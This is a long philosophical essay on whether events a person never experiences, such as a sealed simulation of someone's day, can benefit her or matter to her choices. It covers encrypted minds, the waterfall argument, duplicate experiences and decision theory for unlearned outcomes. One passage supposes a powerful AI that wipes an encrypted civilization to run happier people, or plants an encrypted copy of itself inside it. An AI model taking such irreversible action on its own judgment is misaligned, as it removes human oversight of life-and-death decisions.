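Kagan also argues directly that such secrets can't affect well-being. Anything that benefits a person must change that person, and a person is just a body and a mind, so a change in well-being requires a change in one or the other. The businessman's body and mind are the same whether his wife loves him or only pretends to. Lukas reports that Kagan found the main premise "overwhelmingly plausible" but admitted he had no argument for it.

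Lukas answers that well-being measures how good a person's life is for him, and a life includes more than the person. He asks you to imagine someone with exactly the same body and mind as you who is the only inhabitant of his world. He has no children and no house, and a biographer would have to tell a very different story about him. Even if Kagan is right, his argument doesn't establish the experience requirement, because it allows that a change in someone's body could harm her without her feeling it.

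These cases don't help much with the button, because the businessman's marriage and Judy's institution are large parts of their lives, whereas a stranger's day in a sealed machine is hardly part of yours. You could think that secrets harm the businessman and still deny that the stranger's contented day benefits you.

### The stranger on the train

The most influential case for the experience requirement comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines that he strongly wants a sick stranger to recover, and that the stranger does recover but Parfit never hears about it. He thinks the recovery doesn't make his own life better. Philosophers call his wish a *remote desire*, because its object is so far from his life that fulfilling it seems not to benefit him.

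Under the experience requirement, the stranger's recovery didn't benefit Parfit simply because it didn't affect his experience. Parfit's own explanation was that fulfilling a desire benefits someone only if the desire is about their own life. Heathwood objects that a devoted fan seems to benefit when her team wins, although the match isn't about her life. Lukas objects that the restriction is easy to evade, because Parfit could instead want to live in a world where the stranger recovers, which is a desire about his own life.

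Griffin suggested counting only a person's central aims, such as the wish for one's children to prosper. We then need to know which aims are central, and we can't tell from the strength of a desire alone. Lukas says he intensely wants the Earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days, but this is hardly one of his aims.

Lukas, by contrast, accepts that the recovery benefits Parfit. On his theory, a satisfied desire is good for you in proportion to its intensity, so a mild wish about one stranger brings only a small benefit, which is easy to mistake for none. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, thinks this reply is not enough on its own. Suppose that Parfit is always meeting strangers and forming strong wishes for them, which all come true without his knowledge. Lukas would have to say that Parfit benefits a great deal, which is hard to believe.

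Yu also counts Parfit's presumed wish to know what happened, which goes unfulfilled. If Parfit's wish for the recovery has strength 5 and his wish to know about it has strength 3, then a recovery he never hears about is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to him. We might overlook a benefit this small.

Forrester tests this idea with two Parfits in different worlds. Each wants the number of atoms in his world to be prime, and wants to know whether it is. The number is prime in only one of the worlds, and neither man will ever find out. Let *a* be the strength of the wish about the atoms and *b* the strength of the wish to know. The man in the world with a prime number of atoms scores *a* − *b*, and the other scores −*a* − *b*. The difference is 2*a*, whatever the value of *b*. With strengths of 10 and 1, for example, the scores are 9 and −11.

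A hidden wish to know can therefore explain why the lucky Parfit isn't especially well off, but not why he seems no better off than the other Parfit. Relatedly, Yu concedes that a person may want people to flourish centuries from now much more than she wants to know whether they will. Yu's view then implies that their flourishing would benefit her greatly, even though she never learns of it.

### Benefiting only while you are aware

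Forrester's own explanation is that Parfit wasn't aware of the recovery. Forrester holds that you benefit from something at a given time only if you are then aware both that it is the case and that you want it. Suppose you want a friend to be promoted, and she gets the job without telling you. You then fall out, stop wanting it for her, and hear the news only afterwards. Forrester says you never benefit, because you were never aware of the promotion while you still wanted it.

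In support, he varies the case of the stranger. If Parfit later hears about the recovery, it does seem good for him, though his wish is no more about his own life than before. Heathwood had earlier proposed that believing you have what you want is enough to benefit you, even if the belief is false. Forrester replies that deceiving yourself would then often be the easiest way to improve your life. The table shows when Parfit benefits on each view.

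| What happens | Every satisfied desire benefits him | Belief is enough | He must be aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers and Parfit learns of it | yes | yes | yes |
| The stranger recovers and Parfit has no idea | yes | no | no |
| The stranger dies and Parfit believes a false report of his recovery | no | yes | no |
| The stranger dies and Parfit learns of it | no | no | no |

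Forrester's view is weaker than the experience requirement. A true report and a false one could give Parfit exactly the same experiences, but Forrester thinks only the true one is a sign of any benefit. He can therefore say both that the businessman is worse off than he believes and that Parfit is no better off than he believes. Hawkins finds the same asymmetry in the theory of the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who identifies well-being with happiness that doesn't rest on false information or on values that aren't one's own. Such a view fits our reactions to both cases, while the full experience requirement fits only our reaction to Parfit.

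Yu objects with an example of two more businessmen. Both want love and respect, and neither has any belief about whether he gets them, but only one is loved. Yu thinks that the loved man has the better life, but on Forrester's view neither man benefits. It is hard to imagine someone who longs for his family's love and has no opinion about whether he has it. But if we can imagine him, Yu's verdict is attractive, and it counts against any theory on which benefits require awareness.

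On Forrester's view, the drug in the original button story ensures that you get no benefit. Without the drug, your confidence that the machine is working might count as knowledge. You could then be aware of the contented day as it happened, and Forrester could accept that you benefit until midnight, even though no report ever reaches you.

### Good for whom?

The disagreement about Parfit's stranger is only about whether the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. The recovery is good for the stranger, which is reason enough for Parfit to want it. If an event will never affect you, that may be a reason to deny that it benefits you, but it isn't a reason to stop wanting it.

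Heathwood discusses Mark Overvold's argument that some desire theories of well-being make self-sacrifice impossible. If a person acts voluntarily and knows the facts, she does what she most wants to do. If getting what she most wants is always best for her, she can never knowingly act against her own interests.

Heathwood replies that we should add up all of a person's satisfied and frustrated desires. A woman who gives her savings to a stranger may get what she most wants but then spend years unable to afford other things she wants, and so end up with less satisfaction in total. This makes self-sacrifice possible, but a theory that counts every desire still treats the stranger's good fortune as partly hers.

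The philosopher Robert Adams says more simply that people sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for themselves for the sake of someone else or an ideal such as truthfulness. If a friend who considered only your interests advised you to keep the ten dollars, you could agree with her about your interests and still press the button.

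## Thought experiments about what a simulation contains

You can press the button for the simulated person's sake only if the two days the machine might run differ for that person. An engineer who opened the machine while it ran either day would find voltages switching on a chip. If nothing about those voltages made one day painful and the other contented, you would have no reason to prefer one for the person's sake.

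### From a tortured man to random bytes

Five cases test at what point a physical process stops containing somebody's pain. In the first, kidnappers scan John Smith's brain, torture him, and then restore his mind and body to exactly their earlier condition. In the second, they leave Smith alone and repeatedly simulate his brain undergoing ten seconds of torture. If they connected the right simulated neurons to a speaker, they would hear screaming. In the third, they save every step of that simulation on a disk, then load the saved states into memory one at a time, each overwriting the last. In the fourth, they encrypt the saved states with AES, a standard cipher, lose the key, and load the encrypted states in the same way. The fifth replaces AES with a one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message.

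Torturing Smith is wrong even though no trace of it remains. In the last case, the computer only writes random-looking bytes to memory, which seems to harm nobody. Yet each change leading to that case looks like a technical detail. The puzzle extends beyond ethics, because if Smith learned of the kidnappers' plans, he would want to know which ones he should expect to feel.

Some people think the wrong disappears as soon as a computer replaces the brain, because they don't believe a simulation can feel anything. If they are right, nobody is in the sealed simulation. For anyone who thinks a simulated brain can suffer, the wrong most plausibly disappears at the replay. The simulation calculates each state from the one before, so changing one state would alter everything that followed. During the replay, every state is read from the disk, so a change to one would have no effect on the next. Smith's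 simulated brain suffered when the kidnappers made the recording, and playing it back doesn't repeat the suffering, just as showing a film of a fight doesn't injure the actors again.

If the replay is painless because it would not have responded to changes, then code that never runs could determine whether somebody is in pain. Imagine two computers that go through exactly the same steps, except that one also contains code for situations that never arise. Only that computer would have responded properly if something had gone differently. One can say instead that pain depends on whether each state actually produced the next, but many philosophers explain causation partly by what would have happened otherwise.

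Lookup tables make the boundary harder to draw. A single gigantic table could list Smith's response to every possible series of stimuli, so that a computer would only have to find the right entry. One could instead use a table for each region of his brain, each neuron, or each logic gate in a chip. A computer that looks up what every logic gate does is an ordinary computer. If it can suffer and the single table can't, the difference must arise somewhere in between, perhaps gradually.

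If replaying the recording is harmless, encrypting it first makes no difference. But the two ciphers differ in how many ways the recording could be decrypted. A human brain has about 120 trillion synapses. Storing one byte for each, a thousand times a second, takes 120 petabytes per second, so ten seconds of recording take about 10^19 bits. An AES key has at most 256 bits, so there are at most 2^256 ways to decrypt the recording, and almost certainly only one of them yields anything resembling a brain.

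If the bytes are encrypted with a one-time pad, then for any ten seconds of simulation, there is a key that decrypts the bytes into it. Suppose the encrypted message is 1011, and decrypting means flipping each digit where the key has a 1. The key 1101 gives 0110, which might stand for torture, and the key 0010 gives 1001, which might stand for a nap. The bytes alone give no reason to prefer either reading, and only their history connects them with torture.

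### Computing without decrypting

To run a simulation on data encrypted in the ordinary way, a computer would have to decrypt the data before each step. Homomorphic encryption lets it compute on the data without decrypting them. As a toy example, suppose you want a clerk to add 30 and 12 without learning either number. You add the secret numbers 517 and 208 and give him 547 and 220. He returns their sum, 767. You subtract 725, the sum of your secret numbers, and get 42.

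The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compares the technique to a locked box with gloves built into it. Anyone can use the gloves to handle what is inside, but only someone with the key can open the box and see the result. The toy scheme can only add, but a fully homomorphic scheme can also multiply, and a computer that can add and multiply bits can run any program. Craig Gentry discovered the first fully homomorphic scheme. Nobody has proved that these schemes are secure, though cryptographers generally expect some of them to withstand even quantum computers.

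In an encrypted simulation of this kind, the computer calculates each encrypted state from the previous one, just as it would without encryption. The objection to replays, that their states are read from a disk, therefore doesn't apply.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Somebody homomorphically encrypts a simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer running the simulation appears to turn random strings into other random strings. Drucker asks whether it is nevertheless producing your consciousness. In other versions, the key is lost altogether.

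Aaronson explores a view on which the answer is no, though he doesn't claim to know that it is correct. On this view, a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. It must also lack what he calls a clean digital abstraction layer, meaning a description that an outsider could copy and use to predict the system as well as chance allows. Ordinary computers have such a layer, so the view seems to rule out a conscious simulation on them, encrypted or not. Nobody yet knows whether brains have one. Aaronson admits that he has no convincing direct argument for the view and recommends it mainly because it would resolve so many puzzles.

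### Reading the mail from inside

Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes another case, credited to the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, which lets her encrypt things, but not the private key needed to decrypt them. She uploads her brain to a computer, uses the public key to encrypt the upload, and has the computer simulate her reading the emails. Inside the encryption, Alice seems to read them in plain text, but she can't bring the contents out in any reasonable time. Running the computation backwards would return her to the outside world but would also erase what she had read.

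Suppose you had to decide whether to start this process for an Alice you would never hear from again. You might want her to find good news in the emails, and you could want this only if she would really be reading them.

In a comment on Aaronson's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that Alice should not expect to experience anything inside the encrypted simulation. On her account, the universe runs a program only if physical history would have been different had the program produced different outputs, and Alice has to judge this from what she knows of physics and mathematics. Without the private key, she can't match anything her encrypted self might do to a particular state of the machine. Kosoy allows that the answer may change if Alice knows the key. That makes sense for a theory of what Alice should expect, but it is strange as an account of what the machine contains, because giving Alice the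 key beforehand could change whether anyone was in there.

### From a nearby key to no key

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that an encrypted mind can be conscious without a key. She begins with three sets: *P* contains the possible states of physics, *M* the possible states of all minds, and *R* the possible states of reality as a whole. *R* may include facts that are not part of physics, such as whether our universe is a simulation. A function *f* takes each state of reality to its physical state, and *g* takes it to its mental state. She assumes that any two states of reality with the same physical state also have the same mental state. It follows that some function *h* takes physical states to mental states, so that *h*(*f*(*r*)) = *g*(*r*), though calculating *h* may be very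 hard.

She then assumes that an ordinary digital computer can be conscious and imagines a company that employs simulated people. The company encrypts the simulation while they work and decrypts the results with a key it keeps. It might claim that nobody experiences the work. But the results are the same as without encryption, and they could even include papers about consciousness. She doubts that an extra layer of encoding could remove the experience and leave the work unchanged.

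The company now moves the key away one centimeter at a time until it is a light year off. If distance mattered, the simulated people's consciousness would either stop at a particular centimeter or fade gradually, and neither would change what they do. Then someone destroys the key. If that ended their experience, an event a light year away would have changed their minds instantly and without any detectable effect. So jessicata concludes that the encrypted people are probably still conscious even when no key exists.

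| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Physics and minds are both aspects of one reality | skeptics about physics, and eliminativists, who deny that there are mental states |
| The physical state fixes the mental state | people who think that souls act on bodies, or that an exact physical duplicate of you could actually lack experience |
| A digital computer can be conscious | people who think that only living tissue can feel, or that brains do something no digital computer can |
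| Secure homomorphic encryption is possible | anyone who expects physics to supply enough computing power to break every scheme |
| Encryption with the key nearby leaves consciousness intact | people who accept ordinary computer minds but not encrypted ones |
| Moving the key changes nothing | people who think that consciousness depends on the distance to the key |
| Destroying a distant key changes nothing | people who let far-off events decide whether a mind is conscious |
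| Nobody can efficiently work out the encrypted mind from physics | people who let the distant past fix present mental states, or who doubt that the encrypted mind knows anything |

The premise about digital computers is the most controversial. Someone who grants it will find it hard to reject a later step, because doing so would require consciousness to depend on something that has no effect on the computer. The example of the company shows that the work took place inside the encryption, but concluding that experience took place there too requires assuming that doing such work is enough for experience.

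The argument ends with a trilemma about an encrypted person, who knows what she is experiencing even though nobody could efficiently calculate it from the physical state of the universe. "Efficiently" means in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every key. The first option is that nobody could efficiently calculate her experience even from a complete description of reality. jessicata calls this "mind exceeds reality" and finds it the least intuitive. The second is that whatever underlies physics can compute more than physics can, as it might if a more powerful universe were simulating ours. The third is that reality contains extra information, such as facts about large-scale patterns, that would make the calculation easy. jessicata favors the last two options without choosing between them, and either would make strict physicalism false.

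One commenter, J Bostock, finds the first option the most natural. Bostock sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to work out its contents efficiently. Another reader of *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* makes the related objection that a physical state can determine something nobody could feasibly work out from it, and gives the example of a rainbow. An observer sees at once how the rainbow looks, though it might be hopeless to calculate this from the positions of all the particles, and we don't conclude that rainbows go beyond physics. jessicata replies that the rainbow calculation may not be hard in the way that breaking encryption is, and that a single account should cover both cases anyway.

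Someone deciding whether to press the button doesn't have to resolve the trilemma. Her preference requires only that the simulated day be either contented or painful, which all three options allow. Nobody has to be able to calculate which it is. She knows what the machine will contain because engineers loaded it before they encrypted it.

### An encrypted world with no key

Suppose a powerful AI finds a planet-sized computer running a civilization under homomorphic encryption, and no key survives, so nobody knows what is inside. This kind of encryption is very inefficient, so the AI could use the same hardware to run many more people whom it knew to be happy. If only total well-being matters, it should probably wipe the machine. But if people who already exist have a claim not to be killed, it may have to leave the machine running.

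One argument for wiping an encrypted simulation is that its secrecy is evidence that its inhabitants live badly. A civilization could keep a key or publish some proof that its inhabitants are doing well. Those with the most to be proud of would do so, which would lower the average quality of those still hidden. The best of the remainder would then have reason to publish too, and so on, until only the most horrible civilizations stayed hidden. But this reasoning assumes that the inhabitants chose to be hidden. If an accident or a few rulers destroyed the key, its absence is little evidence of how most inhabitants live.

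The AI may have a third option, which is to encrypt a copy of itself, give the copy access to the simulated world, and let it stop any torture it finds. This may be possible because, in many schemes, the public key that lets a computer carry on the computation also lets anyone encrypt new data into it. Ben Livengood, commenting on jessicata's argument, proposes a similar way for an outside observer to study encrypted minds, though he later notes that some schemes might not reveal the public key to whoever runs the computation.

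The original AI would never hear from its copy, just as the sponsors of the distant colony would never hear from the colonists. It would have to trust the copy on the basis of their shared values.

### The waterfall

Nobody can see which computation a machine is running, and a more radical objection is that there is no fact about which one it is. A waterfall passes through an enormous number of different states in a day. Someone could list these states in order and write beside each one the corresponding state of the simulated person's contented day. The waterfall runs the contented day when interpreted with this list, and the painful day or a game of chess when interpreted with another. Philosophers use this *waterfall argument* against the view that minds are computations, because that view then seems to imply that almost everything has almost every mind.

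If the objection succeeds, you have no reason to press the button for the simulated person's sake. Every river would already contain both of the days you are choosing between, and your ten dollars would not change the total.

jessicata, who makes the point with rocks, mentions two kinds of reply. Chalmers has developed causal ones. On a causal account, a machine runs a program only if its parts affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that don't happen to arise. If your opponent makes a different move, a chess computer answers it. The waterfall doesn't, because the list covers only the states that actually occurred. This is the requirement that made trouble in the replay case, since it lets unused code matter. It does rule out waterfalls.

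The other reply, developed by Jeff Buechner, restricts interpretations to computationally realistic ones. To write the waterfall's list, you have to work out the entire simulated day first, so the list contains everything of interest and the water contributes nothing. With an ordinary computer, you can use a short manual of what the voltages stand for to read off results you didn't already know.

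Encrypted minds seem to bring the problem back when the encryption is a one-time pad. The key is as long as the recording, so some key can turn any string of bits into any mind. As with the waterfall, whoever writes the key supplies the contents. A homomorphic scheme's key is tiny compared with the record of a whole day, so its keys can produce only a minute fraction of the possible readings, and almost all of them produce noise. Finding the right key may be hopeless, but anyone who had it could decrypt the day quickly. The encrypted machine therefore passes a test based on the length of the interpretation but fails one based on the difficulty of finding it.

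The prisoner in the box feels pain regardless of how many words it takes to describe him. The length of the description is only a sign of whether the machine or the interpreter is doing the computation. This is a matter of degree, so there could be strange devices for which no definite answer exists, and a preference about what they contain would be neither satisfied nor frustrated. There is a definite answer for a computer that engineers programmed to simulate one person's day.

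### Running the same day twice

The kidnappers ran their ten seconds of torture over and over. If the runs were identical, it isn't obvious that a thousand were worse than one. Aaronson raises the question with a computer that runs each step of a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote, just to catch errors. He asks whether it produces three consciousnesses, and whether it matters if the three runs take place on different planets or in different centuries.

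Nick Bostrom calls the two possible answers *duplication* and *unification*. Two identical runs contain two experiences under duplication, and one experience that happens in two places under unification. The answer affects what your ten dollars can buy. Suppose ten machines are about to run exactly the same painful day, and each has its own button.

| Buttons pressed | Painful days, if duplicates count separately | Painful days, if duplicates count once |
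|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 1 |
| one | 9 | 1 |
| nine | 1 | 1 |
| all ten | 0 | 0 |

If duplicates count once, pressing the first button adds a contented day but prevents no pain. The next eight presses make no difference, and only the tenth prevents the pain.

If the universe is big enough to contain an exact copy of every possible brain state, unification implies that you could never add an experience to the world or remove one, because the same pain and happiness would exist elsewhere whatever you did. Anesthetics, for example, would not reduce the amount of pain in the world. Most people would sooner give up unification than accept this.

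Counting duplicates separately also has problems. If an engineer made every wire twice as thick in a chip that runs a mind, the chip would presumably still contain one mind. The engineer could then slowly slide a sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire until two separate circuits carried identical signals. If there are two minds at the end, it's hard to say when the second one appeared. The amount of experience might instead grow gradually as the insulation goes in, but it is unclear what one and a half experiences would be.

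Aaronson adds a reversible computer that simulates your brain and then undoes every step to clear its memory. While it undoes the steps, you might have the same experience again, or have it backwards. Or you might have had no experience at all, since the computer ends exactly where it began. If undoing a computation could cancel the pain in it, you could rescue the simulated person after the day was over, which you can't do in the original story.

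### Simulated trees

Someone who agrees with Moore about the unseen beautiful world may want forests to exist whether or not anyone experiences them. She needs to know whether a simulation can contain a forest, which doesn't depend on consciousness.

A simulated tree may be real, as a pattern of data on a chip, without being the tree you wanted. Chalmers's claim that objects in a lifelong simulation are real therefore may not show that a simulation can give you what you wanted. His claim is easiest to accept if you imagine that you have always lived in a simulation. You would have learned the word "tree" from simulated trees, so you would be right to say that there was one in your garden. But you learned the word from plants with sap and bark, and a machine running a simulation in a locked room contains no such plants.

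An agent who values objects has to decide which of their properties she values. A conservationist who wants oaks to survive gets nothing from a simulated oak. Someone who values the shape of a mountain range might be satisfied with a simulated one, provided that the computer stores the whole shape. But to save computation, a programmer could have the computer work out only the parts of the landscape that the inhabitant looks at, so the far side of a mountain wouldn't exist even as data. The inhabitant's experiences would be the same, so someone who cares only about experiences would have no objection, but someone who values the mountain's shape would lose part of what she values.

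### Reading preferences off a machine

Another person might want the simulated person to get what he wants, whatever that is. She then needs a fact about his preferences, but the machine stores only numbers. Caspar Oesterheld's Bayesian method is one attempt to infer preferences from a physical system. The general idea is to combine how probable the system's behavior *s* would be if it had preferences *u* with how plausible *u* was beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, P(*u* | *s*) is proportional to P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*).

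For example, suppose the simulated person chooses between sun and shade ten times and picks shade nine times. Someone who likes shade might pick it 90 percent of the time, and someone indifferent would pick it half the time. These choices are about forty times as probable if he likes shade as if he is indifferent. If you had thought he was four times as likely to be indifferent as to like shade, you should now think he is about ten times as likely to like shade as to be indifferent.

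This calculation doesn't involve feelings, so a person who cares about preference satisfaction could use it without deciding whether the simulated man is conscious. For the same reason, it may attribute preferences to things that have none. A falling stone, for example, behaves just as it would if it wanted to reach the ground. To exclude the stone, one has to build a view about what kinds of things have preferences into P(*u*) or into the choice of which systems to examine.

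Bayes' theorem also doesn't help an observer who lacks the key to an encrypted simulation. The machine's states look equally random to her whatever the simulated man wants, so as far as she can calculate, P(*s* | *u*) is the same for every *u*, and she is left with the probabilities she started with.

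## Choice theory for outcomes that are never learned

Someone without the key to an encrypted machine can't work out what it contains, but she may still have to decide whether to press its button. Under expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, she needs a probability and a utility for each possible outcome, where the utility is a number for how much she wants that outcome. She multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

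The utilities come from her preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. The conditions concern lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. A small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference. Finally, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both lotteries must not change which one she prefers, a condition called independence.

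None of these conditions depends on what the outcomes are or who will see them. A woman violates them if she prefers a contented day to a dull one, a dull one to a painful one, and a painful one to a contented one. But she can satisfy them all while preferring a contented day to a painful one inside a machine that nobody will ever open. Even a man who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime can satisfy every condition.

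### The button in numbers

Suppose that losing ten dollars costs you 1 unit of utility, that the painful day counts as −50 and the contented day as 10, and that the button works 90 percent of the time. These figures already include whatever weight you give a simulated person relative to an ordinary one. If you don't press, the day is painful and your score is −50. If you press, your score is

−1 + (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −50) = 3.

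The two days are 60 units apart, so a button that works with probability *p* gains you 60*p* units on average, and you give up 1 unit to press it. Pressing it is worthwhile even if it works only one time in fifty.

An agent who values only what she will observe herself assigns no value to the simulated day. She still loses 1 by pressing, because the ten dollars would have bought something she'd have noticed.

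| What the agent values | Score for pressing | Score for not pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the simulated day and the money | 3 | −50 | press |
| only her own observations | −1 | 0 | don't press |

The two agents have the same evidence and agree about how often the button works. Neither breaks any of the conditions, so neither is irrational under expected-utility theory.

Some formal models of artificial agents adopt the second agent's values from the start. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) defines utility over sequences of perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it is like assuming that a person cares about his perception of his family and friends rather than about them. Other models let an agent's reward depend on states it can't perceive.

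### Lotteries that never resolve

Economists already model preferences about events that the agent won't live to see. Alaoui (2010), in *Essays on the Information Acquisition of Doubt-Prone Decision Makers*, points out that people in a very common kind of model care about what their descendants will consume after they die. The standard theory can't represent a preference between learning about such an event and never learning about it.

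Suppose a host doesn't know whether the omelet he served was good, and let *p* be the probability that it was. His expected utility is *p* × *u*(good) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(bad) whether or not he will ever find out, so the formula implies that he is indifferent between finding out and never knowing. Yet some hosts would rather not find out, and others would badly want to know.

Alaoui (2012), in *The value of useless information*, argues that counting "good, and he knows it" and "good, but he doesn't know it" as different outcomes doesn't fix this. If *p* is 1, the host is already certain that the omelet was good, so the two outcomes must have the same utility. The same reasoning applies to a bad omelet when *p* is 0. Once the utilities match in both cases, the totals match for every value of *p* in between, and the host is indifferent again. The theorist also can't treat "in doubt" as a single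 outcome with a fixed utility, because being in doubt should be almost as good as knowing the omelet was good when *p* is close to 1, and almost as bad as knowing it was bad when *p* is close to 0.

Alaoui instead treats a gamble whose result the agent never learns as a prize, which he calls an unresolved lottery. In the standard theory, preferences range over *L*₀, the set of lotteries over a set of outcomes *Z*. Alaoui's agent has preferences over a larger set, *L*₁, of lotteries whose prizes can be outcomes in *Z*, which the agent learns, or lotteries in *L*₀, whose results the agent never learns. For example, the host faces a lottery of this kind if a guest promises to give an honest verdict if a coin lands heads and to say nothing if it lands tails.

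The usual conditions now apply to this larger set. Alaoui adds a certainty axiom, under which an agent is indifferent between observing an outcome for sure and receiving an unresolved lottery that is certain to produce it. In the simplest version of the model, independence also holds when the agent compares one unresolved lottery with another. It follows that the agent ranks his options by

*W* = Σ *qᵢ* *u*(*zᵢ*) + Σ *rⱼ* *u*(*v*⁻¹(E *v*(*fⱼ*))).

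Here *qᵢ* is the chance that he observes outcome *zᵢ*, and *rⱼ* is the chance that he ends up with the lottery *fⱼ*, which he never sees resolved. He uses one utility function, *u*, for outcomes he learns and another, *v*, for unresolved lotteries. To value an unresolved lottery, he calculates its average *v*, finds the sure outcome with the same *v*, and takes the *u* of that outcome.

Suppose the omelet scores either 0 or 100 with equal probability, *u* is the square root of the score, and *v* is the score itself. If the host finds out, he gets half of 0 plus half of 10, which is 5, the same as if he knew that the omelet scored 25. If he never finds out, he gets the square root of the average *v*, which is √50, or about 7.1, so he prefers not to ask. If we swap the two functions, finding out is worth 50 and not finding out is worth 25, so he asks. Alaoui calls the first host doubt-prone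 and the second doubt-averse. If *u* and *v* are the same function, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility and the host is indifferent.

The certainty axiom is more restrictive than it looks. A mother who is certain that her son is graduating today in another country may still want to watch the ceremony. Alaoui excludes such wishes by defining observation as learning the outcome, and the mother gains nothing from that because she is already certain of the outcome.

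### The genetic test

Alaoui's main example is Huntington's disease, an incurable and eventually disabling disorder of the nervous system. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of developing it. Adults can take a predictive test, and a prenatal test can show whether an unborn child will have the disease. Alaoui cites several studies that found little demand for the prenatal test.

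In the 2008 version of *The value of useless information*, Alaoui adds that people are significantly less willing to take the prenatal test than the predictive one. He thinks the two choices reveal different preferences. An adult who declines the predictive test only postpones the news, because he will find out if he falls ill. The disease typically begins between the ages of 35 and 55, so a parent who declines the prenatal test may die without learning whether the child will get it.

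Parents can have other reasons to decline the test. It carries a small risk of miscarriage, and some parents would never end a pregnancy. Alaoui answers that the result could still help those parents decide how to raise the child. Parents may also fear that people who learn the result will treat the child differently, a reason Alaoui sets aside without answering. The low demand therefore fits his model but isn't much evidence for it over these other explanations.

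These parents can still care whether their child has the disease. In the model, *v* rises as the outcome improves, so a doubt-prone father still prefers a healthy child he never hears about to a sick one he never hears about. He might pay a great deal for a treatment and also pay to avoid learning whether it worked. A curious neighbor might pay nothing for the treatment but something to learn the result.

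People may even want to stop themselves from finding out. Alaoui imagines a man who pays to destroy a letter containing the results of his child's paternity test, because he would rather not know but expects to become curious later. The drug in the sealed simulation could appeal to someone for the same reason.

### Whose risk is it?

In the earlier version, Alaoui writes that an agent with an unresolved lottery faces no risk of getting the worse outcome, since he observes neither outcome, and that his final prize is the lottery itself. This makes sense for a host who mainly wants to think of himself as a good cook. It is less convincing for the button, because someone who presses it is trying to prevent a painful day, which the simulated person may suffer whether or not the presser ever hears of it.

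If she cares only about what happens in the machine, she has no reason to use different functions for days she will hear about and days she won't. Her *u* and *v* should be the same. Ordinary expected utility theory can therefore describe someone who only wants the simulated person to have a good day, though it can't describe the reluctant parents.

The agent who values only her own observations doesn't fit Alaoui's model. She is indifferent between a contented day and a painful day if she will observe neither. The certainty axiom would then require her to be indifferent between observing one and observing the other, but she isn't. The model does allow for a person who cares only about what she believes, because being certain of an outcome gives her the same belief as observing it. Choices that fit the model therefore can't show whether someone cares about the event or about her beliefs.

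### When free information helps

Refusing a free test seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, deciding after seeing free evidence never has lower expected utility than deciding now, and has higher expected utility if the evidence might change the decision. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

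Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the contribution that evidence *k* makes to the expected utility of act *j*. Someone who decides now has to choose one act for all possible evidence, so her highest expected utility is maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*). Someone who sees the evidence first can choose the best act for each piece of evidence, so her expected utility is Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*), which is always at least as large.

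Suppose an engineer offers to tell you, before you choose, whether the button works. The table gives the utility of each combination.

| | The button works (90%) | The button is broken (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 9 | −51 |
| Don't press | −50 | −50 |

Without the engineer's help, you press and score 3. With it, you press only if the button works, so you score (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × −50) = 3.1. The extra 0.1 comes from saving ten dollars in the one case out of ten where the button doesn't work.

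A log of the simulated day that you read after midnight can't help you choose anything, so this calculation gives it a value of zero. If you would pay to read the log, you want to know for some other reason, and if you would pay to avoid it, you have a preference that the calculation omits. The parents who decline the prenatal test are a harder case because the result could help them with later decisions. Alaoui holds that they don't contradict the theorem, since their preferences cover a larger set of prizes than the theorem does. A simpler explanation is that even a free test may disturb their peace of mind.

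Skyrms lists several assumptions behind the proof. One is that looking must not change anything that matters. This fails if, for example, someone checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Another is that the agent is certain she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent who is uncertain how she will revise her probabilities may be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. The theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what it is evidence for. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise probabilities, given plausible rules for how they should choose.

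Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false and that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only if it is a way of doing that. Reading the engineer's report meets this condition, but reading the log after midnight does not.

### Can choices reveal such a preference?

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices. A critic might object that a choice can't reveal a preference if the chooser never learns the outcome. A shopper who buys a new brand of coffee gets to taste it, and if she buys it again, she probably likes it. Someone who presses a button whose effects she will never observe learns nothing that would lead her to press it again or to stop.

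But the shopper chose her first bag before she tasted it, and that choice revealed something about what she wanted. A choice is evidence about how someone ranks her options as she understands them, whatever she learns later. An experimenter could therefore offer buttons that work with different probabilities. If the outcome is worth 60 units to you and every ten dollars costs you 1 unit, you should pay up to $540 for a button that works 90 percent of the time, $300 for one that works half the time, and nothing for one that isn't connected. Somebody who pays the same for all three values pressing the button rather than the outcome.

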